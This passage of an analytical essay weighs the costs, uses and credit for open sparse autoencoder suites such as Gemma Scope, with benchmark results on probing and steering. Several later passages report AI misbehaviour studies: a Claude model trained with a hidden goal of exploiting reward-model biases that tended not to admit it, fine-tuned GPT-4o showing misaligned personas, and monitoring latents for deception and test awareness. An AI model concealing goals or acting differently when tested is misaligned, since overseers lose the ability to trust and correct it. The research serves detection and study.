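A single good-sized autoencoder thus cost less than $1,000, which most university groups could afford. The computation for the whole suite cost about 300 times as much, a ratio that does not depend on the hourly rate. These prices leave out salaries and failed runs, which would add a great deal. But the claim about cost is correct only for a suite that covers every layer. Work before Gemma Scope is consistent with this. Google DeepMind names three earlier papers that decomposed more modern models, usually at a single layer. One is from Anthropic, one is from OpenAI, and the third, by Engels and colleagues, came mainly from MIT.

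Storage is the largest expense and the easiest to avoid. Google DeepMind found it far cheaper to keep activations on disk than to produce them again, but at the rental prices assumed above, producing them again is cheaper. Ten days of storage for one site costs about 770 dollars, while running Gemma again costs 500 dollars. A month of storage pays off only if the group would otherwise run the model five times or more. An outsider could train several autoencoders during one pass and discard the activations, so the lack of 20 pebibytes of disk space need not have stopped anyone.

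The commenter's remark about the scaling experiment applies differently to open and closed models. An autoencoder with 34 million latents, as wide as Anthropic's largest, would have about 240 billion weights if it read from Gemma 2 9B. Training it on 8 billion tokens would require dozens of processors and cost roughly 40,000 dollars for the final run alone. A well-funded laboratory could afford that, but most individuals could not. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run the experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, whatever their budget.

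Using a finished autoencoder takes far fewer resources than training one. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B has about 940 million weights, which take up 1.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. The language model takes up about 18 gigabytes at the same precision, so both fit on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Google DeepMind found that the lower precision had a negligible effect on fidelity.

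Later projects show how cheap a modest suite can be. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* offers self-trained autoencoders for all 64 layers of a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each has 40,960 latents and uses OpenAI's TopK method, with the same settings for reviving dead latents. At the prices above, the whole set would cost only about 80 dollars to train, because each autoencoder was trained on just 110 million tokens, about a seventieth of Gemma Scope's usual 8 billion. All of those tokens came from computer code. The set is meant to help train a small model that drafts text for the large one, so it is unlikely to replace a general suite.

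Some researchers need to train their own autoencoders despite the open releases. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines language models after pruning, which removes some of a model's weights to make it smaller. Pruning changes the activations, so autoencoders trained on the original model may no longer fit the pruned one. The autoencoders trained for the study are public, along with its code and data.

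### What outsiders would have had without Gemma Scope

Open sparse autoencoders existed before any of the 2024 papers on large models. Anthropic's April notes describe work by Marks and colleagues, who trained them on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Pythia-70M. Gemma Scope later covered the same three kinds of site. The group used the autoencoders to find which latents produced a given output, then removed some of those latents to make the model less biased. Bloom had published a set for GPT-2 small, and OpenAI added another in June. Outsiders therefore had plenty of material for studying sparse autoencoders as a technique.

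These sets could not support research on abilities that such small models lack. Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small recall few facts and have no official chat version that declines to answer questions. The relevant alternatives for studying those subjects are suites for larger models, and several soon appeared. EleutherAI released autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, in 2024. That October, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University published Llama Scope, which covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The company Goodfire followed in January 2025 with autoencoders for one layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B.

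Llama Scope is the closest substitute for Gemma Scope. It came out about three months later, so Google DeepMind made a full suite for a model of this size available about three months sooner than it would otherwise have been. The gain would be larger if the Fudan team drew on Gemma Scope, as the name suggests it did to some degree. Llama Scope also shows that a university team could produce a full suite, which weakens the argument that only industry could afford one.

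The largest later suite from a different company is the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which has 544 autoencoders, two for every layer of seven Qwen models. Like the smaller code-only set, it uses TopK and gives OpenAI's auxiliary loss for dead latents the same weight of 1/32. The team reports a negligible number of dead latents in almost all of the autoencoders. OpenAI never opened GPT-4, but its published recipe reduced waste in training autoencoders, which made it less expensive for others to train them on models OpenAI had nothing to do with.

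| Date | Developer | Largest model covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M |
| Early 2024 | Bloom | GPT-2 small |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-2 small |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 2 9B in full, 27B at three layers |
| 2024 | EleutherAI | Llama 3 8B |
| October 2024 | Fudan University | Llama 3.1 8B |
| January 2025 | Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B at one layer |
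| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemma 3 27B |
| May 2026 | Qwen Team | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |

A company may also have its own reasons to publish a suite. The Qwen Team's paper presents autoencoders as a tool for building models. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how active they were on the faulty answer and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the answer stayed in English. The team then added a related penalty to later training to make such switches rarer.

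### Two uses of the open suites

Download figures are weak evidence of who benefited. The Next Web's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* gives Google's download total for the language models and a count of more than 100,000 variants that developers have published. Most people who download a language model want to run it rather than study its internals. Individual projects are more informative, although a few examples cannot show how common such work became.

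Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied why a language model sometimes invents facts about a person or film and sometimes admits that it does not know. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked Gemma 2 to supply facts about each. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest. Then they searched every layer for latents that told the two groups apart. For latent $j$ and one type of name, the score was

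$$s_j = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f_j$ is the fraction of names on which the latent is active. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types. A latent that scores 0.9 for players but 0.2 for songs therefore ranks below one that scores 0.6 for everything. To find latents for unknown names, they reversed the subtraction.

One of the resulting latents is active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The latents that generalised best were in the middle layers. The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown names to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. When they added the direction of the "unknown" latent to the activations, the model declined to answer almost every time. The "known" latent had a weaker, opposite effect, and in one example it led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist. For comparison,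 the researchers also added ten random latents at the same strength. The added direction was about twice as long as the activation, so the test may exaggerate what the latent does in normal use.

This study depended on the breadth of the suite because the researchers did not know in advance which layer to look at. Even the narrowest set for Gemma 2 2B has more than 400,000 latents across its 26 layers. They repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope and found similar but less pronounced effects. Without Gemma Scope, they could probably still have reached the main result, but a few months later and from a weaker signal.

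Ferrando and colleagues are less clearly outsiders. The two lead authors listed affiliations with the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and ETH Zürich. But they did the work in the MATS training programme, and their two co-authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had helped to make Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind also lists both lead authors among the suite's pre-release testers. Because they had access to its makers as well as its weights, their success does not show what someone with only the weights could have done.

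The other project came from Anthropic, which had kept its own autoencoders private. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws attribution graphs, which partly show the steps a model takes from prompt to output. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the software library. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built a version that runs in a web browser.

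The graphs for Gemma 2 2B use the transcoders from Gemma Scope, which predict an MLP sublayer's output from its input. Google explains why transcoders suit this purpose. If a researcher holds the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents becomes linear, so its strength is easy to calculate. Leaving aside the model's normalisation steps, an earlier latent with value $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ adds

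$$f_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the weighted sum of a later latent with encoder direction $e_j$. If $f_i$ is 4 and the product of the two directions is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 2. If the later latent's whole sum is 5, that one connection accounts for two-fifths of it. The software computes such links, and users can then change a latent's value to test whether the graph was right.

Anthropic reports using the tools to examine multi-step reasoning and the handling of several languages in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma, Anthropic's method ran on Google DeepMind's transcoders, through a website that neither company owns. Anthropic could have trained its own transcoders for Gemma, so Gemma Scope probably saved it work rather than making the project possible. For a user who types a prompt on the website, all four barriers are close to zero.

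### What happened when other research tools became open

These examples cannot show how much research Gemma Scope caused, because nobody can observe the same field without it. Economists have studied cases in other sciences where such a comparison was possible.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied access to genetically engineered mice. DuPont held rights to two techniques for making them, Cre-lox and Onco, and restricted how academics could use the animals. In the late 1990s it signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that removed most of the restrictions. Each kind of mouse has a paper that first described it, which scientists who use the mouse usually cite. Murray and colleagues compared 130 of these papers on the affected mice with about 2,000 on mice that the agreements did not cover. They used difference-in-differences, which subtracts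 the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group to remove trends common to both.

In this 2009 draft, annual citations to the affected papers rose by 30%. Citations by senior authors who had not used the mouse before rose by 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was also larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which had been harder to obtain, than for Onco mice (27%). The published version, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), confirms that openness drew in new researchers and more varied lines of work. It also reports no fall in the creation of new mice, contrary to the worry that people stop making tools if they have to share them.

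In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020), Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan studied satellite images from NASA's Landsat programme. From 1985 to 1995, a private operator sold the images for $4,400 each and forbade buyers to share them. In 1995 the programme returned to the US government, the price fell to $2,500, and scientists could share images for free. Some regions already had many usable images and others had few, partly because of cloud cover and technical faults. Nagaraj and colleagues treated the regions with many images as the group affected by the change, and found that the number of papers per region tripled.

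Growth came mostly from scientists at lower-ranked universities and outside the richest countries. Adjusting for how much each group published, newcomers were also 15% more likely than established users to publish on a place nobody had studied with Landsat before. Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates for the spread of study locations descriptive, not causal, so they are weaker evidence than the threefold rise.

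Both cases suggest that open tools help newcomers most, and the mouse case suggests a larger effect where access had been tighter. If the same holds for sparse autoencoders, Gemma Scope should have mattered most for work across many layers, because outsiders could already train autoencoders on single layers. A similar study of Gemma Scope would need a period when outsiders had the model but not the autoencoders. That period lasted only a few weeks for Gemma 2 9B and less than a day for the 2B version, so the effects of the weights and the autoencoders are hard to separate.

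The other problem is that researchers may have switched models. If Gemma Scope led ten groups to study Gemma instead of Llama, the total amount of research would stay the same, but a comparison of the two models would show Gemma up by ten and Llama down by ten, for an apparent effect of 20. Switching could inflate the mouse estimates in the same way.

### Gemma Scope 2 and the models that stayed closed

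In December 2025, Google DeepMind released a second suite, for the Gemma 3 family.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with every layer covered | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B |
| Chat versions | 9B at three layers | All five sizes, every layer |
| Autoencoders that span several layers | None | Four-layer versions for every size; cross-layer transcoders for 270M and 1B |
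| Activations stored | About 22.5 petabytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Parameters trained | Hundreds of billions | More than 1 trillion |

The most important change for outsiders is the coverage of chat models. Ferrando and colleagues had to find their latents in the base version of Gemma 2 and hope that they carried over to the chat version. For Gemma 3, Google trained each base model's autoencoders further on the chat model's own answers to prompts from two public collections. It also added a penalty on latents that are active too often, which it found could eliminate those active on more than 10% of tokens.

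The autoencoders that span several layers address a different weakness. A model may build up one concept over several layers, and separate autoencoders then each find only a fragment of it. A single autoencoder that reads from all of those layers can give the concept one latent. With a simple implementation, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Google made this growth nearly linear with a variant of fast routines by Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's paper. Even so, it trained the most demanding kind, the cross-layer transcoders, only for its two smallest models.

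At the storage price assumed earlier, storing 110 petabytes would cost $2.2 million a month, about five times as much as the first suite. Anyone who can buy a graphics card can use the leading suite, but fewer groups can afford to make the next one, so outsiders depend on a few organisations to keep publishing. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the team has given basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but released the suite anyway in the hope that others would find it useful.

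Newcomers appear to be using the open suites. According to the same announcement, ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, will move its exercises from the 2024 suite to the new one, so the first suite had already become teaching material. Google credits the first suite with enabling research on hallucination, on secrets that a model has learned and on training safer models. This is the developer's own account, but work by Ferrando and colleagues supports the claim about hallucination.

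Other organisations have also opened up more of their work. Neuronpedia made its code public in March 2025 and by that November covered Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, according to its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Several of the releases Neuronpedia now features come from Anthropic, which in 2024 had released neither its autoencoders nor the underlying model.

None of this has opened the companies' leading commercial models. Claude, OpenAI's commercial GPT models and Google's Gemini all fail the condition on weights, which the definition of access makes essential. Anthropic's original papers on circuit tracing studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, as Willison (2025) noted in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The free circuit-tracing tools launched with support for models of one and two billion parameters. An outsider can use them to check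 whether the method gives sensible answers on Gemma 2 2B, but not whether Anthropic's findings about Haiku are correct.

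## Whether later results on usefulness change the credit

Google DeepMind gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders partly because the method had done poorly in practical tests. Those tests support a sceptical argument about credit. A share of the credit for a result cannot be worth more than the result, and scaling up sparse autoencoders was worth little because they have not beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. On this argument, it matters little whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind deserves the most credit for scaling them up.

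### How credit depends on value

Under the Shapley value, credit depends on how much the result is worth, because the shares add up to the value of the whole. If the result loses 90% of its value, each share falls by 90%. But the ratio between the shares stays the same, so Anthropic and OpenAI would still have equal shares.

The ratio changes only if some contributions lose more value than others. In the earlier illustration, the two labs produced a shared result worth 4 units and each added 3 units of its own, which gave each lab 5. Suppose the shared result's value falls to 2, one lab's own work keeps its value of 3, and the other's falls to 1. The shares are then 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. Whether later tests change the division of credit therefore depends on which parts of the 2024 work they undermined.

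A result can also be valuable as information. Someone had to train large sparse autoencoders before anyone could compare them with simpler methods, and other researchers can use a clear failure to decide where not to spend their time.

### Casper's ten predictions

People have doubted the usefulness of large sparse autoencoders since they first appeared. On 5 May 2024, 16 days before Anthropic published its paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper predicted what the company's next paper on the subject would contain.

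| Prediction | Probability | Met, in Casper's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that people judge by eye | 99% | Yes |
| Edits to the model chosen because they are easy | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Removing a harmful behaviour that appeared in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | No |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No |
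| Restricting a model to its intended uses without listing the unwanted ones | 20% | No |
| Detecting anomalies without training for the task | 15% | No |
| Training the model to resist attacks on its latents | 10% | No |
| Fixing a new fault that did not appear in the training data | 5% | No |
| Making arbitrary edits by hand | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each prediction it met and $-p$ for each it missed, where $p$ is the probability assigned to that prediction. The total was 0.26 − 1.00 = −0.74, and Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed.

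The score is a weak basis for that conclusion. It equals the number of predictions met minus the number expected, or 3 − 3.74. The three predictions met were exactly the ones Casper thought likely. If the predictions are independent, this was the most probable single outcome, with a chance of about 25%. The paper would have scored above zero if it had met one more prediction.

Casper's criticism of the evidence was stronger. Anthropic had shown selected examples and had not compared its edits with the many established ways of changing a model's behaviour. A better experiment would have chosen a list of edits in advance and then tried to make them with the autoencoder. He also worried about "safety washing", which means promoting research as safety work when it has not made anything safer. He mentioned a policy memo claiming that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being black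 boxes.

One reader replied that the venture capital firm behind the memo was to blame, since Chris Olah of Anthropic had just told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained. Casper thought this was basically fair but said that broad claims in research papers contribute to such misconceptions. Another reader argued that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models, because there had been reasons to expect it to work either better or worse there.

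Casper later made a similar list for the next paper from any of the three labs. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the outcome would depend on how a team divided its work into papers, and recommended predictions with dates. The Manifold market on the original list, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, would resolve to "yes" if researchers achieved eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It resolved to "no". This is only mild evidence against the method, since a "yes" required five of the seven missing items within a year.

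Even Casper expected some practical success. When forecasters on another site gave sparse autoencoders a 63% chance of beating other methods on a practical task within a year, he called the figure surprisingly low.

### AxBench and its partial rebuttal

The comparisons Casper had asked for arrived in early 2025. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of detecting a concept in text and of steering a model towards it. It used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each one had a latent that supposedly represented it. The other methods learned from up to 144 example texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

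For detection, the measure was the AUC, which is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a random text with the concept than to a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For steering, each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean

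$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

which punishes a failure on any one count. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the whole score 0.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
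| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the example texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Much of the poor detection came from the latents' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and picked whichever latent best separated the example texts, the AUC rose to 0.917. But that procedure needs labelled examples, and a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 with the same examples. Selecting latents this way did not improve steering.

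The difference between averages performed worse than latents in Anthropic's small test of May 2024, though Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that it might do better with more data. In AxBench, which used more data, it won about 59% of its steering comparisons with latents, counting ties as half.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offered a partial rebuttal. They matched Gemma Scope latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept only the best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents came close to LoRA's score in AxBench, but not to prompting's. The result shows that some latents steer well if researchers choose and label them carefully, but not that a concept picked in advance will have such a latent. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model and expect it to be more useful in research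 than in products.

### Probes on 113 datasets

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when they use latents instead of activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 Gemma Scope latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a classifier on those latents.

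They expected latents to help most when the training data were poor, because a probe that uses a few meaningful units should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. So they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half of the labels at random, and tested some probes on altered text, such as translations.

A researcher who tries many autoencoders and reports the best will find some wins by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this with a test they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from five standard types of classifier and then from the same five plus the latent-based ones. They then compared the two choices on new data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell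 slightly. Adding latents brought no average gain when data was scarce or unbalanced either. With wrong labels or altered text, where validation data would mislead, they compared latents directly with an ordinary probe and again found no advantage.

One example of the failure on altered text is a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC dropped to 0.64, so the latent, which had seemed to represent a concept, was closer to a detector for the English phrase.

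An earlier Anthropic study had reported a slight advantage for latents, using each latent's highest value over the whole prompt instead of its value on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents won on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. They then gave the ordinary probes a better way to combine tokens, and the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they built a strong alternative.

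The probe measure in OpenAI's June 2024 paper has the same weakness. It compared latents with single dimensions of the residual stream. An ordinary probe can use all the dimensions at once, so it is much harder to beat.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight designs dating from 2023 to December 2024, including Gated, TopK and JumpReLU. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. This agrees with SAEBench's results and further weakens the case for TopK and JumpReLU.

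### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task it cared about. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported trying to detect harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text designed to get round a model's refusals), and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the harmless prompts looked dangerous, such as those that asked only for the number of words in a harmful text.

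An ordinary linear probe scored an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent matched it, even on the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also lost up to 0.048 in AUC on the new prompts, so the reconstruction had discarded some information that the task required.

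Based on this result and outside work, including AxBench and the probing study, Smith and colleagues moved away from basic research on sparse autoencoders. They speculated that the field was "over-invested" in the method. They still planned to use it as one tool among others while studying topics such as how training changes models and how deception works inside them.

They also reported one success. While comparing harmful with harmless prompts, they noticed that a latent for question marks was among the best at telling the two apart. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. They removed this and other accidental differences before the main test, so latents had helped to improve the data on which a linear probe then outperformed the latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also used latents to find faults in datasets, but showed that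 ordinary probes could expose the same faults.

### Finding concepts that nobody specified

Sam Marks, whose group had trained the open autoencoders for Pythia-70M, doubted that the probing experiments were a fair test. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones, because the experiments test whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the team had not changed its mind because of probing alone. He said that several practical attempts had failed, the autoencoders had known defects, and most of the successes seemed contrived or concerned only discovery.

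In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) defend sparse autoencoders mainly as tools for discovery. In probing and steering, a researcher names a concept and the method acts on it, which many methods can do. But nobody can train a probe for a concept that nobody has thought of, and an autoencoder produces a long list of candidate concepts to search.

Their best evidence is earlier work by Movva and others on text data. They trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. Movva co-wrote the position paper, so this is not an outside assessment, but sparse autoencoders did beat simpler methods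 on a practical task, so the sceptical claim about their usefulness is too broad.

Discovery also tolerates errors that would make a detector useless. Once a latent has led a researcher to suspect that protest headlines attract readers, the researcher can label the headlines directly and check, even if the latent misses half of them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data. An incomplete list of features can still contain something new, but researchers cannot use it to check everything a model represents.

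The best-known discovery inside a language model came from Anthropic (2025), which used transcoders, close relatives of sparse autoencoders, to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan its rhymes. But when the first line ended in "grab it", units for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the line ended in "habit". They did not have to specify in advance that the method should detect a plan. Anthropic acknowledges that other methods can often address the same problems, that its own captures only a fraction of the computation, and that it takes hours to understand the model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words.

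In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score its answers during training. The model tended not to admit this, but latents revealed it. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later noted that a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, also worked well. He concluded that understanding training data was easier than he had realised, which lowers the value of interpretability in general, not just of autoencoders.

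OpenAI also found a use for the method in 2025. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's researchers compared latents before and after the fine-tuning and found several that corresponded to misaligned personas. Strengthening a "toxic persona" latent produced bad behaviour in a normal model, and weakening it reduced that behaviour in a fine-tuned one. Tom Dupré la Tour, second author on OpenAI's 2024 paper, was one of the researchers.

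Marks sees most of the value of sparse autoencoders in correcting a model's reasoning when nobody has data that isolate the fault. His group had used them to remove a classifier's reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender. But deleting gendered words from the text turned out to work well on the same task.

### Use in safety assessments, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has since included internal analysis in its system cards, the assessments it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and measured how its behaviour changed. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists latents among its "practical tools for investigating model behavior", along with attribution graphs and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

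Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, goes further. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model and found latents for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and monitored latents for deception, distress and awareness of being tested. The later card for Claude Opus 4.7 reports the same approach.

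These uses show that a leading developer finds the method worth the expense, which is better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration such as Golden Gate Claude, but they do not show that it beats the alternatives. Developers can name a concept like deception in advance, and for such concepts ordinary probes have usually done at least as well in public tests.

In June 2026, Anthropic called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool" for characterising safety-related behaviour, but said that they produce too many activations to read and that many of the active latents concern syntax or particular words. If 100 latents are active per token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 50,000 activations. The turn-averaged autoencoder from Anthropic's fellows programme averages the activations over a whole reply first, which leaves about 100.

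In one example, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of a reply 77% of the time. But when it used the latents to pick the right reply out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents, compared with 95% with ordinary ones, because the averaging had removed specific details along with the clutter.

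### Three bets or one shared opinion

Three leading companies scaled up the same method. How strongly this suggests that the method is promising depends on whether they judged it independently. Suppose a lab backs a promising method 70% of the time and an unpromising one 30% of the time. One lab's backing multiplies the odds that the method is promising by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Three independent decisions multiply them by about 12.7, which turns an even chance into 93%. If two of the labs just followed the first, the factor is still 2.3 and the chance is 70%.

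The three teams were in contact before the 2024 releases, so their work was not fully independent, and the ties continued afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) has co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many of the outside groups. It lists Jeff Wu, who co-wrote OpenAI's June 2024 paper, under Anthropic. When Smith and colleagues explained their change of direction, they wrote that they had put much of their energy into sparse autoencoders "along with much of the interpretability community".

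The three labs may have shared an opinion without blindly imitating each other, since each could examine the published results of 2023 for itself. In 2025 Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same public evidence, and Google DeepMind cut back while Anthropic continued. The right factor probably lies between 2.3 and 12.7, so the number of labs involved is weaker evidence about the method than the tests are.

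### Tests that the open suites made possible

AxBench, the probing study and the rebuttal by Jørgensen and Hansen all used Gemma Scope, and Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main results with Llama Scope. Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, could run their experiment for most forums on a single machine within 24 hours.

The negative evidence comes from autoencoders with at most about a million latents, on models of up to 9 billion parameters. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the number of latents made little difference to their probes. This suggests that using 34 million latents would not have reversed the result, though nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check.

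These tests reduce credit most for methods whose main achievement was lower reconstruction error, chiefly those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They reduce it less for Anthropic's use of latents to find intermediate steps in Sonnet's reasoning, which Anthropic extended in its work on Haiku.

It makes more sense to count reliable evidence against the method as a benefit of Google DeepMind's open release, though the company had not advertised that use. If poor results simply lowered the value of the autoencoders that produced them, Google DeepMind would lose credit for letting outsiders run the tests, while Anthropic and OpenAI would be protected by having kept theirs private. Llama Scope would have provided some of that evidence anyway, but none of it could have come from the autoencoders that the other two companies did not release.
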